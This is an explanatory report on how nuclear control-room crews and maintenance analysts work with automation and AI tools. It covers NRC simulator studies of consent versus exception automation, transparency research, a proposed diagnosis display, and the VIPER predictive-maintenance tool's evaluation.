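The two approaches differ in how they close the damaged generator's steam valve. Under management by consent, the screen shows a proposal to close the valve on generator B. The operator compares the generators' radiation readings, and the valve closes only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the screen shows that valve B will close in, say, ten seconds, and the valve closes unless the operator stops it.

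Automation can wait for the operator's consent or act by exception, meaning it proceeds unless the operator objects. The choice matters most when the operator is too busy to answer. If the automation proposes isolating generator B and B is damaged, waiting for consent leaves the leak path open, while acting by exception closes it. If the leak is in generator A, waiting delays the response, but acting by exception isolates a healthy generator and leaves the damaged one connected.

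Let q be the share of proposals that are wrong, D the harm of delaying a right action and W the extra harm of carrying out a wrong one. When the operator does not answer, acting does less harm than waiting if

qW < (1 − q)D

If one proposal in ten is wrong, exception is the safer default as long as a wrong action does less than nine times the harm of a delay. The safer default can differ between steps of the same procedure, so a designer could use exception for a valve that is easy to reopen and consent for an action the crew cannot undo.

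### Faster responses and more time pressure

Watkins and colleagues compared the two levels at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme with simulators in Maryland and Florida. The 45 participants were recruited from the University of Central Florida and took part for course credit. Their average age was 21, and none had operated a nuclear plant. They trained with slides, a demonstration and hands-on practice.

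Each participant played one reactor operator in a crew of three. Researchers following a script played the senior reactor operator and the second reactor operator, so every participant had the same colleagues. The simulator left out the physics of the plant so that everyone saw the same events. That makes the results easier to compare, but a participant's mistake could not develop into a plant upset.

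The crew followed an emergency procedure for the loss of all alternating-current power. A separate screen showed the instructions and the automation's answers. In 17 of the 25 steps, the participant checked the state of a valve or instrument. In four, they watched for a change in an instrument reading, and in the other four they operated a control. They also had to watch 12 gauges as a secondary task, which the NRC used to measure spare capacity.

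The researchers planned for each participant to complete the scenario twice, once at each level, in a balanced order, but some did not finish both runs. The automation gave a wrong answer in two of the checks. During training, the researchers had described it as highly reliable but not perfect.

| Average result | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, all tasks | 8.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Response time, checking | 6.1 s | 4.7 s |
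| Response time, operating a control | 8.6 s | 6.9 s |
| NASA-TLX overall (0–100) | 22 | 25 |
| NASA-TLX time pressure (0–100) | 19 | 28 |
| Spoken workload rating, checking (1–5) | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Spoken workload rating, operating a control (1–5) | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Spoken workload rating, watching an instrument (1–5) | 1.59 | 1.51 |

Participants responded faster under exception (p < 0.01) but felt more time pressure (p < 0.01). Their spoken workload ratings were higher overall (p < 0.05), but their overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly. Watkins and colleagues had expected the higher level of automation to reduce workload. They suggest that participants had to track the time left to stop each action and watch the automation as well as the gauges.

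Brain theta activity and variation in heartbeat also pointed to a heavier load under exception, but the oxygen readings showed no difference. Participants rated only one task, watching an instrument, as slightly easier under exception. All the loads were light, and a rise from 22 to 25 on a 100-point scale would hardly matter to a crew. The time pressure could matter more in a real emergency, when the operator must also answer alarms and talk to colleagues.

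Participants were about 1.5 seconds faster per step under exception, or roughly half a minute over the whole procedure. Part of this gain may come from the design of the two levels, because participants did not have to approve the automation's correct answers under exception. The shorter response time therefore does not show that they understood the plant sooner.

Watkins and colleagues measured performance only by response time, so they did not report how often participants stopped the automation when it was wrong. They planted two wrong answers in each run, which gave them up to 90 opportunities across 45 people at each level (consent and exception) to see whether an error got through. F, the share of wrong answers an operator accepts, can be measured at both levels. Under consent, it counts wrong proposals that the operator approves, and under exception, it counts those that the operator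 fails to stop. If F were the same at both levels, requiring consent would add a click without stopping a larger share of errors.

### Trust brought into the simulator

The Checklist, given after each run, showed no significant difference in participants' trust in the automation between the two levels. Average totals were in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84 (midpoint 48). Watkins and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the automation too little, given that it was right about 90% of the time.

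The scores do not show that participants trusted the system too little. A total of 55 is an average answer of 4.6 out of 7, and nobody has worked out which answer a person should give about a system that is right nine times in ten. Someone who has just seen two errors in 25 steps might reasonably choose a 5. To show that trust was too low, the researchers would need evidence that participants had rejected right answers or wasted time checking them.

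Participants who had said beforehand that they intended to rely on automation tended to report more trust afterwards. The correlation was 0.37 under consent and 0.43 under exception, so this earlier attitude accounted for 14% and 18% of the variation in trust (the correlations squared). The Perfect Automation Schema did not predict trust in either condition.

The second experiment's results were similar but less consistent. Intention to rely on automation predicted trust in one condition (0.41) but not clearly in the other (0.24). People who intended to rely on automation also tended to do better on the gauges, perhaps because they were willing to leave the main task to it and so had more attention to spare. People with high expectations of automation did worse on one of the main tasks.

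These last patterns may be partly chance. Watkins and colleagues calculated 180 correlations between earlier attitudes and accuracy in that experiment. About nine would pass the usual 5% threshold if there were no relationship. Nineteen passed, but several of those counted the same behaviour twice. A plant could use an attitude questionnaire to decide which operators to observe more closely in training, but the evidence is too weak to justify using one to predict who will miss an error.

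### A measure of dependence that mixed two things

The second experiment had 31 participants, again without nuclear experience, and used the same scripted crew. Watkins and colleagues kept to management by consent and varied how much the automation helped participants find controls and instruments. A blue box marked the exact control or instrument in the easier condition, and a larger area containing it in the harder one.

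The procedure grew to 45 steps. In the 20 new steps, participants adjusted the plant's power to follow grid demand. The automation proposed a rate of change, which participants had to accept if it was below 50 megawatts a minute and reject if it was above. The automation was wrong in six of the 45 steps. The larger boxes raised the mental demand rating from 24 to 31 but did not change accuracy or overall workload, which was about 17 out of 100 in both conditions.

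The researchers also calculated dependence on automation, which they defined as the percentage of steps in which a participant followed its recommendation. These are the averages over both conditions:

| Task | Steps | Wrong answers from the automation | Accuracy | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17 | 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Watching an instrument | 4 | 1 | 83% | 47% |
| Operating a control | 4 | 1 | 92% | 74% |
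| Changing power | 20 | 2 | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy and dependence scores are identical for checking and changing power because Watkins and colleagues calculated both scores with the same formula. The formula adds the right answers that participants accepted to the wrong answers they rejected, then divides by the number of steps. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore counts as depending on the automation.

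The formula can give a lower score to the person who followed the automation more often. For example, two people might each make 17 checks in which the automation gives two wrong answers. One accepts every answer and so follows the automation 100% of the time, but the formula gives 15/17, or 88%. The other rejects only the two wrong answers and so follows the automation 88% of the time, but the formula gives 100%.

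The low dependence figure for watching an instrument, 47%, may reflect participants' alertness as much as their distrust of the automation. Each of these steps lasted five minutes, and the automation gave its answer ten seconds after the step ended. A participant who noticed the change first and tapped the panel did not count as depending on the automation. Dependence on this task was higher with the larger boxes (52% against 41%), possibly because participants who took longer to find the instrument were more likely to wait for the answer.

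We can learn more about reliance from the accuracy figures than from the dependence figures. Participants got an average of 16.05 of the 17 checks right. At most 15 of those came from accepting right answers, so on average they rejected at least 1.05 of the two wrong ones, or just over half. The same calculation for changing power gives at least 1.47 of two, or nearly three quarters. The researchers counted acceptances and rejections separately, so they could calculate H and F exactly.

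Watkins and colleagues found no significant correlation between trust and dependence, and take this as support for Patton and Wickens's view that the two can diverge. That view may be right, but this result adds little support because, for two of the four tasks, they compared trust with accuracy rather than dependence. By their own estimate, an experiment with 31 people also had only a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation. They also suggest that the automation's errors left trust intact, but the experiment can't show this because both conditions contained errors.

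The most worrying result for designers is that participants noticed only 58% of the gauge drops, although they rated their workload as very low. Of the main tasks, they were also least accurate at watching an instrument. During that task, brain activity linked to alertness was lower than in the others, while the oxygen readings suggested more effort. Watkins and colleagues interpret this as the strain of sustained attention, and they warn against assuming that operators of highly automated reactors will have attention to spare for several units at once. Licensed operators might do better because they are trained to monitor, but they would also have to keep it up for a whole shift.

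### From automated procedures to AI tools

Neither experiment used a learned model. The researchers decided in advance which answers would be wrong, and participants could usually expose an error by looking at one valve or comparing one number with 50. An AI diagnosis combines many readings, and a wrong diagnosis may fit most of them. Operators would probably find such errors harder to catch, so the rejection rates of at least a half and three quarters should not be applied to an AI adviser.

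A learned model's errors may also come in clusters. The automation in these experiments made a few scattered mistakes, but a learned model may be wrong for a whole event if the fault was missing from its training data. During such an event, an operator who has learned that the tool is right nine times in ten would expect the next answer to be right when it is likely to be wrong.

The lessons about the division of work depend less on the technology. A time limit for stopping an action can create pressure whether the action comes from a fixed rule or a neural network. People can overlook a secondary task even when the main one is easy. Earlier work at the NRC's facility found broadly similar workload responses in students and former operators on simple procedural tasks, which makes the workload results more credible for real crews. That work did not compare the two groups' trust, and experienced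 operators have better grounds for doubting a wrong answer.

*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator control task. Each degree combined levels of automation at the stages of a decision ladder, a model of the steps an operator takes from noticing a signal to acting on it. The seventh degree, consensual operation, and the eighth, high automation, gave the best combined results.

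This supports consent as a workable choice for a control task, but not as the best choice everywhere, since a higher degree of automation did equally well. Steam generator control is continuous, and the operator soon sees the effect of each adjustment, whereas a crew may get no such feedback on a diagnosis until it has acted on it. Watkins and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people lost more situation awareness when automation failed at a higher level than at a lower one. A comparison of levels therefore needs to include runs in which the automation fails, or it will favour the higher levels.

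### Showing the workings or showing the reasons

Operators can stop automation from taking a wrong action only if they can tell what it is about to do. Designers call this transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (2020) that the word has two opposite meanings. In human factors, it usually means that people can see the automation's goals, activities and inner workings. In fields such as remote operation, it means that the automation works so smoothly that people can focus on the task without having to notice the automation.

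Electronic stability control in cars is an example of seeing through. It corrects a skid silently, and a driver would gain little from a display of its calculations. Boeing took the same approach with a flight control system on the 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. The company left the system out of the crew manual and transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor set the system off, and the pilots struggled to counter automation they could not see or understand.

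A display can also let operators see into the automation by showing how the system works inside, such as its rules or the structure of its model, or by showing what it is doing at that moment and why. During the emergency, a message that the system was lowering the nose because one sensor showed a steep climb would have given the 737 MAX pilots something to compare with their other instruments, whereas the software's code would have been no use to them.

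The distinction matters more for AI because many models are too complex for anyone to follow. Skraaning and colleagues describe a compromise called attainable comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for an otherwise opaque system's decisions. However, that rationale can be convincing without matching what the model did. The risk is lower when the rationale gives reasons that operators can check against the instruments, such as a rising radiation reading.

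Experiments with real crews suggest that more information does not always help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two, displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, including controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions), and performance improved. In the last, the automation carried out procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

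An AI agent that works through a procedure more closely resembles the automation in that last study. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They reviewed the evidence for the most ambitious model of transparent displays, which US military researchers developed, and found that it had weak or inconsistent effects on workload and situation awareness. Making automation more visible does not guarantee that operators will notice errors, so a developer has to test whether a particular display helps them do so.

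### Presenting a diagnosis

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) designed a display for the moment before a crew chooses a procedure. They started from the mistakes operators could make at each stage, such as missing an alarm, mistaking the cause or misjudging the time available, and worked out what information would help prevent each one.

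The display puts the most likely condition in a yellow panel, together with the number of the matching procedure. Selecting it opens a list of other candidates with the model's confidence in each. The remaining panels help the operator judge the diagnosis:

- **Time:** a colour-coded panel shows how long the plant has before it trips.
- **Cause:** a diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, orange and yellow.
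- **Conditions for the procedure:** a true-or-false table shows whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the suggested procedure.
- **Faulty instruments:** a warning appears if the software detects a bad signal.

Operators can select an item in any of these panels to see the relevant readings and their trends on the same screen. This makes it easier to check the diagnosis against the evidence, which the formaldehyde adviser seemed to discourage. The entry conditions are especially useful because they come from the plant's procedures and give the operator a test that does not depend on the model's reasoning.

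The layout also hinders the comparison that Cho and Lee want operators to make, because operators have to open the list to see any candidate but the first. Under time pressure, many may act on the yellow panel alone. Bye raised the related question of whether an adviser should give one answer or several hypotheses. If the model gives one condition a confidence of 48% and another 45%, showing only the first hides that the model can barely distinguish them. The display could open the list automatically whenever the top two are close.

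The instrument warning has a similar gap. It appears only when the software detects a fault, so the absence of a warning could mean that the signals are good or that the software has missed a bad one. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and accuracy. Those trials should include wrong diagnoses shown with high confidence, because a well-organised display could make them more persuasive.

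### What a coordination test should include

The NRC experiments held the crew constant by scripting it, and Watkins and colleagues list the absence of real team dynamics as a limitation. A coordination test needs complete crews who can argue, misunderstand one another and divide the work as they normally would. The burst tube could provide the scenario, with an AI tool that identifies the damaged generator and automation that can isolate it:

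| What to test | Event in the scenario | What assessors record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The tool proposes isolating a generator while the supervisor is on the phone | Who approves or stops the action, on what evidence and after how long |
| Disagreement | The tool names generator A, but the radiation readings point to B | Whether anyone objects, what the crew checks and who settles the matter |
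| Shared advice | The tool changes its diagnosis on one operator's screen | Whether the others learn of the change and know that it came from the tool |
| Taking back control | The automation stops halfway through the isolation | How long the crew takes to establish which valves have moved and to finish by hand |

Before the test, the plant has to decide which actions the tool may start, who may approve them and whether any crew member may stop them. Its procedures should state these rules. It makes sense to let more people stop an action than approve one, because a needless stop usually only causes a delay. If the crew loses two minutes looking for someone with permission, the assessors have found an organisational fault that a better model would not fix.

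Crews also need a rule for when they disagree with the tool. They could compare its diagnosis with an agreed set of instruments, and follow the normal procedure if the two still conflict after a set time. As in a test of individual operators, assessors should run the same event with a correct diagnosis that looks surprising at first. They should also record objections that a crew member raised and then dropped, since these show whether someone gave up a justified doubt because of the tool or a senior colleague.

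Sharing the tool's advice can weaken the checks that crew members make on one another. Suppose each of two operators would miss a wrong diagnosis one time in five. If they check independently, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second operator only reads the first one's screen and agrees, both miss it in close to 20% of cases. To help prevent this, the second operator can look at the plant's readings and name the damaged generator before hearing the tool's proposal. Assessors can then see whether the second check was independent.

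Dickerson and colleagues conclude that displays should show the automation's status, availability and actions, and that operators need ways to redirect and correct it as well as disengage it. SINTEF (2025), a Norwegian research institute, has added questions to the CRIOP checklist for control rooms about whether operators can understand what an AI system is doing and why, and whether they can easily take over from it.

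Suppose the automation has stopped the feedwater to the damaged generator and is closing its steam valve when the operator interrupts it. The operator needs to know whether the valve is open, shut or partly open, and which steps remain. Assessors should measure how long the crew takes from the start of the handover to state both correctly, and compare that with the time that plant conditions allow. They should also interrupt the automation at different points, because a crew that copes well before any valve has moved may struggle when half of them have.

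The Halden Project (2024) lists ongoing research, including simulator experiments on automation failure in small modular reactors and small studies with single operators. Studies with single operators can measure how long one person takes to notice that the automation has stopped, but testing whether that person tells the others, and whether two crew members then reach for the same valve while nobody watches the water level, requires a full crew.

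## How did a nuclear utility and a laboratory assess a maintenance tool?

Idaho National Laboratory and the US utility PSEG assessed VIPER, a tool for predictive maintenance, which means servicing equipment when its condition requires it rather than at fixed intervals. They chose an easier setting than an emergency, because maintenance staff dealing with a clogged pump usually have much longer to question an AI diagnosis than a crew with a burst steam generator tube, who have only minutes. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works and how nuclear staff reacted to it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's product description, *VIPER*, the tool is for system engineers and monitoring analysts. They work outside the control loop, so the trials provide only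 indirect evidence about operators.

### From river debris to a diagnosis

PSEG's Salem plant uses river water to cool the steam that leaves its turbines. Each of its two units has six large circulating pumps, with racks and moving screens that catch debris and marine life. Grass and other material can still build up and restrict the flow, which engineers call waterbox fouling. With less water carrying away the same heat, the water warms more than usual, the condenser works less well and the plant generates less electricity. The system is not safety-related and staff can clear the fouling, so it is a fairly low-risk place to try an AI tool.

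Sensors record each pump's vibration, motor current, motor and bearing temperatures, and how much the water warms. Salem's records from 2009 to 2020 contain ten kinds of fault, but most were rare and some happened only once. VIPER's models therefore learned only three conditions (healthy, waterbox fouling and a fault in the pump's diffuser), so they would give a pump with a failing bearing one of those labels.

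Walker and colleagues also trained a model only on data from healthy equipment, so that it would flag anything unusual. It detected fouling with moderate success but missed every diffuser fault. This is a poor result for a model meant to catch unfamiliar faults, because the diffuser fault was the rare one.

Three models make the main diagnosis: a random forest, a support vector model and a neural network. They can vote, or the most confident of them can decide. The team showed both methods on four cases:

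| True condition | Random forest | Support vector model | Neural network | Majority vote | Most confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Fouling | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Diffuser fault | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Fouling | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

Four cases are too few to choose between the methods. Letting the most confident model decide worked here because the neural network was confident and right, but a model that was confident and wrong would also overrule the other two. Walker and colleagues point out that if the neural network is always the best, the plant could use only that model.

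### How the screen shows evidence

VIPER displays each model's diagnosis and confidence percentage next to the combined result. It also uses a method called LIME to show which readings counted for or against each model's diagnosis. Other graphs compare current readings with the plant's history and show forecasts of future readings.

In the third case, the support vector model reported fouling, while the other two models reported a diffuser fault. An engineer who opened the history graph would see the water warming more than usual, which is typical of fouling. The random forest had relied most on the temperature of one motor bearing, which was between about 91 and 108°F. In the historical data, diffuser faults cluster in that range, between the usual values for healthy and fouled pumps. The engineer can weigh these two clues and order an inspection. But the records contain very few readings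 from diffuser faults, so the range may reflect the circumstances of those few cases.

VIPER also checks whether a new case resembles the models' training data. If it does not, the models are extrapolating and their confidence is less reliable. In the demonstration, the check classed all four cases as outliers, including the healthy pump, so it gave an analyst no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. Walker and colleagues suspect that the check was too strict because healthy readings dominated the training data.

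### Questions for a language model

VIPER's help tab lets users ask a language model about the diagnosis, the plant or old work orders. The user supplies a reference document, and the software adds relevant text from it to the question. Walker and colleagues showed why the document matters by asking a model what a "CWS" is in a nuclear plant. The model described a "Condensate Water System" when it had no reference, and a criticality warning system when it had a document on an unrelated subject. It described the circulating water system only when it had the right document.

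A separate program splits each answer into single statements and checks them against the reference. The score is

factscore = supported statements / all statements

The help tab uses this check to colour the answer. Sentences supported by the reference are green, with darker green for stronger support, and neutral sentences are yellow. Sentences that contradict the reference have no colour, so the statements that most need attention look like ordinary text.

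The check is sometimes wrong. In a comparison with human judgements, 77% of the statements it marked as supported were actually supported, so an answer with 20 such statements would contain about five unsupported ones. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) warn in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* that language models can also express high certainty about a wrong answer. The colours at least depend on something outside the model, but that is only the document the user chose.

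One of the laboratory's own examples shows the risk of relying on old records. The question was whether staff have to report a fish caught in the trash racks. The software found two work orders from 2010 which recorded that the Atlantic sturgeon was not endangered and therefore not reportable. The model's answer repeated this, although the question had not named a species, and included a note that its information ended in 2011. The US government listed the Delaware River's Atlantic sturgeon as endangered in 2012, but a check against the old work orders would still support the model's answer.

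The team asked another model, which describes images, to explain seven numbered areas of VIPER's main screen. It missed one, invented another and misread the peak of a graph. It also took "DT", the differential temperature of the water, to mean "Decision Tree". Walker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it interpreted all areas and plots correctly. The team used open models from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still depend on the plant keeping its records up to date.

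### Human, technical and organisational readiness

Walker and colleagues wanted to advance what they call human, technical and organisational readiness. They give no formal list of what belongs under each heading, but the work and the needs they describe can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Dimension | What it concerns | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Whether staff understand the tool, trust it and can check its results | User studies, a clearer interface, evidence beside each diagnosis |
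| Technical | Accuracy, explainability, data quality and links to existing plant systems | More data, better models, tests against known faults |
| Organisational | Roles, training, responsibility and whether staff feel able to object | New data specialists, training in checking AI results, follow-up after installation |

They use the phrase "readiness levels" but describe no steps, criteria or pass marks for any of the three. They call their workload and awareness scores critical indicators of VIPER's readiness for people, but don't give it a Human Readiness Level.

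Naming the dimensions is still useful because it shows that organisational readiness has the least evidence. The laboratory tested VIPER's models and asked people about its interface, but it did not test a procedure, a training course or a division of responsibility at PSEG. The laboratory says the user studies improved both human and organisational readiness, but opinions about an interface are mainly evidence of human readiness. To assess organisational readiness, PSEG would have to show, for example, who decides when an analyst disagrees with VIPER's output, and who is responsible when a pump fails after VIPER rated it healthy.

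### Innovation week

Nuclear plants are secure sites, so researchers find it hard to reach the people who work there. The laboratory was able to reach PSEG employees at a two-day innovation event the company held for them at a training centre outside the security fence. Visitors to the laboratory's booth watched a demonstration of two to five minutes and then answered up to four questions. Between 14 and 24 people answered each question, including at least three control room operators.

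Most participants responded positively. The most common answer to a question about missing information was that nothing was missing, and 17 of 22 people found nothing unnecessary. Three wanted to see normal limits beside the current values. Two wanted an estimate of the time to failure, which PSEG had also requested earlier, because a planner cannot tell from a diagnosis alone whether a repair can wait until next week. Others preferred an overview screen with details underneath.

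For the last question, visitors chose between two future experiments. Seven preferred a study of whether more information increases trust, and five preferred a study of whether VIPER's diagnosis improves decisions. This split only weakly supports Walker and colleagues' inference that users see trust as a priority, because 12 people choosing by coin toss would split at least this unevenly about 77% of the time. The comments are better evidence, since several visitors suggested their own ways of building trust.

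The praise also deserves some skepticism, because visitors had watched the tool for a few minutes without using it and gave their opinions aloud to the team that had just demonstrated it. The researchers had planned a paper questionnaire but switched to interviews because more people responded to them.

### Seven people and a shared screen

The second study gave people more time with VIPER. All seven participants had some experience of or exposure to nuclear maintenance, totaling 50 years. Their average age was about 36, and they rated their skill with technology at 6.2 out of 7. They took part remotely and told a researcher where to click.

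For the first ten minutes, participants explored the interface without any introduction and said what they were thinking. This think-aloud method shows where a design confuses people. Most understood the tabs and menus, but a set of check boxes puzzled most of them. A researcher then explained the tool and took them through a case of waterbox fouling. Afterwards, participants answered interview questions and filled in questionnaires.

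Five of the seven participants found the diagnostic data clear, and two found it too complex. On a scale where 7 means simple and clear, six participants gave the interface an average of 5.2. Everyone could tell which tab they were on, but one person misread the diagnosis. With so few participants, the share of users who would make that mistake could be from under 1% to 58% (a 95% confidence interval). A larger test should measure this share, because a user who misreads the diagnosis cannot benefit from the evidence for it.

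The workload ratings used NASA-TLX on a scale from 1 to 20:

| Factor | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Physical demand | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Time pressure | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Effort | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Frustration | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Performance | 8.3 | 5.9 |

Walker and colleagues describe time pressure, effort and frustration as relatively low, as one would expect when a researcher operates the software and nothing depends on the result. Performance ratings varied most, perhaps because some people overlooked that a high number means poor performance.

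The participants rated their situation awareness on a nine-topic version of SART, also on a scale from 1 to 20. Their ratings averaged 16.0 for the information available, 12.7 for attention, 9.7 for complexity and 11.6 for familiarity. The team did not combine the ratings into a total. The 16.0 suggests that people felt well informed, but they had no changing plant to keep track of, so the scores can't show whether VIPER would help them do that. SART's item on mental workload averaged 11.1, well above the 7.0 the same people gave for mental demand on the other questionnaire. Differences in wording may explain the gap, but the gap is another reason not to rely heavily on either number.

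None of the results shows whether users would notice a wrong diagnosis. The laboratory could have tested this with its fourth voting example, in which two models outvoted the one that had correctly found fouling. The researchers could have shown participants the screen for that example, asked what was wrong with the pump, and recorded who rejected the majority's answer and which graph they used.

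### What changed on the screen

Earlier user research had already led the team to change VIPER's interface. The first version, in 2022, showed a diagnosis with a rough level of confidence. Analysts wanted to compare the model's reasoning with their own way of working, so the team added the historical graphs. Several participants in the 2024 sessions singled out these graphs as helpful.

The 2024 sessions led to seven recommendations, of which Walker and colleagues had implemented two by the time of their report:

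| What participants found | Recommended change | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Most did not understand the check boxes | Align them and link them visibly to the list of important readings | Yes |
| Four expected the zoom to enlarge graphs, but it changed the text size | Move the control and add zoom buttons to the graphs | Yes |
| Two said the combined diagnosis did not stand out from the three separate ones | Make it more prominent | No |
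| Some missed descriptive labels | Add them, especially to graphs | No |
| Three wanted more context, such as what a healthy pump looks like | Add running times and comparisons | No |
| Four considered the shaded range around the forecast unnecessary | Use a lighter grey | No |
| Two thought larger graphs might seem more important | Make all graphs on a page the same size | No |

Making the combined diagnosis more prominent probably matters most for safety, since confusion between four diagnoses on one screen could explain why someone misread the result. The lighter grey is a questionable improvement because the shaded range shows how uncertain the forecast is, and a paler shade would make that uncertainty easier to overlook. If users don't see the point of the range, a label explaining what it means for the next repair might help more.

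### Trust but verify

The laboratory bases its approach to trust on existing nuclear practice. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* that plant personnel do not rely on a single source of data for a decision. They call the approach "trust but verify". VIPER gives a diagnosis, and the analyst checks it against the signals and the history before ordering any work.

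The same report describes a survey at a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation and control. Respondents seemed likely to be comfortable acting on a tool's recommendation without understanding the algorithm, if the tool gave them enough information to trust it. That fits Bye's view that users need reasons more than an explanation of how a model works internally. But the survey did not test whether respondents would check the evidence.

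Analysts can best verify a tool's output against information that could show it to be wrong. VIPER's crowded screen provides less of this information than it appears to, because all three models use the same sensors and learned from the same records. A faulty temperature sensor could cause errors in all three, and the graphs would display the same faulty reading, so agreement among the models is not confirmation from three separate sources of data.

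An analyst who doubts a diagnosis could get a more independent check by asking for the pressure at the pump's inlet. Fouling usually raises this pressure, which staff measured by hand because there was no online sensor. People on their rounds also notice things that no model is designed to detect. Walker and colleagues give the example of a leaking pipe in another system, and warn that replacing inspections with sensors could lose such observations. A plant that cuts its rounds to save money may therefore also lose its best way to verify the tool.

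The practice also makes VIPER's value harder to establish. If analysts always do their own calculations, VIPER's diagnosis might save them no time and change none of their decisions. Walker and colleagues propose to compare decisions made with and without it. The study should measure how quickly analysts decide as well as how accurately, because a tool that leads to the same decisions sooner would still be worth having.

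### Fear of replacement

Three remarks at innovation week alluded to AI "coming to replace me". Walker and colleagues conclude that people in the nuclear industry distrust AI for reasons beyond the quality of its output. They argue that lasting use depends on psychological safety, meaning that employees feel secure enough to raise concerns, propose ideas and try new methods. Staff remain responsible for maintenance even when an AI tool advises them, so they have to be free to disagree with it.

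The argument is plausible. An analyst who suspects a wrong diagnosis has to say so, perhaps to a manager who has just paid for the software. If analysts keep quiet, the developer never learns of the error and the tool appears more reliable than it is. But the laboratory did not measure psychological safety at PSEG or compare places with more and less of it. Three remarks show that the worry exists, but not how common it is or whether it affects use.

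One visitor suggested presenting VIPER more clearly as a tool that saves users time and management money. That may not reassure staff, since the money could be saved by cutting their jobs. In slides on the project, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) contrasts costly "labor-centric" maintenance with low-cost predictive maintenance. A utility that wants honest reports about the tool would do better to tell staff before the trial begins what it plans to do with the hours saved.

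### Other barriers to adoption

User acceptance is one of six groups of barriers that Walker and colleagues identified in 2023. The others are historical, technical, economic, regulatory and stakeholder barriers. The technical group includes access to data, its quantity and quality, the expertise a plant needs, governance and cybersecurity. Walker and colleagues also discuss how the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain.

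*Barriers to adopting artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies in nuclear power* (Hall and Agarwal, 2024) suggests easier access to plant data, a friendlier regulatory environment, and investment in user trust and explainable AI. Access to data alone was not enough for VIPER. The laboratory had 12 years of Salem's data but still could not train its main models on most faults, because reliable equipment seldom fails. Pooling records from several plants would help, and the laboratory has worked on methods for transferring models between them. Interface design cannot make up for the missing fault data, but a clear statement of which faults the tool covers would stop users from assuming that it covers the rest.

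### Later work and the study of trust over time

Walker and colleagues also outlined an experiment on how trust develops. Users would enter their own diagnosis before seeing VIPER's, which would keep their first judgement independent, like the second operator's check in the burst-tube test. The researchers expect trust to grow as the two diagnoses match more often.

However, agreement is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Suppose an analyst and VIPER agree on 85 of 100 cases, but both are wrong in five of those 85. Of the 15 disagreements, VIPER is right in nine. The analyst's trust would rise after the five shared errors and fall after the nine cases where VIPER was right. The researchers could prevent this by using historical cases and revealing the true condition each time. This would also let them measure how well users tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, as *Application of Signal Detection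 Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* proposes for language models.

The laboratory does not appear to have published results from this experiment. The programme for ANS's June 2025 conference, *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology (NPIC&HMIT 2025)* (2025), lists an expert evaluation of a predictive maintenance chatbot and a human factors evaluation of a machine-learning maintenance interface. At the same conference, Yamani and colleagues reported that they were using a simulated chat based on VIPER's to test how colour-coded answers affect users' behaviour, trust and eye movements. They planned to compare students with laboratory employees but had no results yet. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a structured framework for evaluating language models in nuclear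 plants.

Most of the evidence on VIPER so far comes from the organisation that built it. Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the laboratory, owns the software and offers it under licence. The findings may still be right, and the team published unflattering details such as the failed vote and the missed diffuser faults. But a utility considering a licence would learn more from a trial run by outside assessors with the utility's own analysts.

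## What must be shown before an AI tool enters a control room?

Operators in an emergency may have only minutes to question an AI tool's advice, unlike the analysts who use VIPER. A nuclear plant therefore needs evidence from complete crews before it installs such a tool.

US regulations require control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, but they do not specify how a plant must prove this. NRC staff judge the evidence using the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012). Only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind a plant, so the model is guidance, but a plant that departs from it must still convince the reviewers who use it. In April 2025, the NRC's page for NUREG-0711 still listed the 2012 revision as the newest.

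### The NRC's review model (guidance)

The model divides human factors work into 12 elements and four phases. The table applies it to the AI tool that shows the crew which steam generator is leaking in the burst-tube scenario.

| Phase | Elements | What the plant would do for this tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management, operating experience, function allocation, task analysis, staffing, important human actions | Give a human factors team the authority to hold back a faulty product, study problems with earlier tools, and list isolating the right generator among the actions that matter most to safety |
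| Design | Displays and controls, procedures, training | Decide where the diagnosis appears, what the crew does if it disagrees, and how operators learn the tool's limits |
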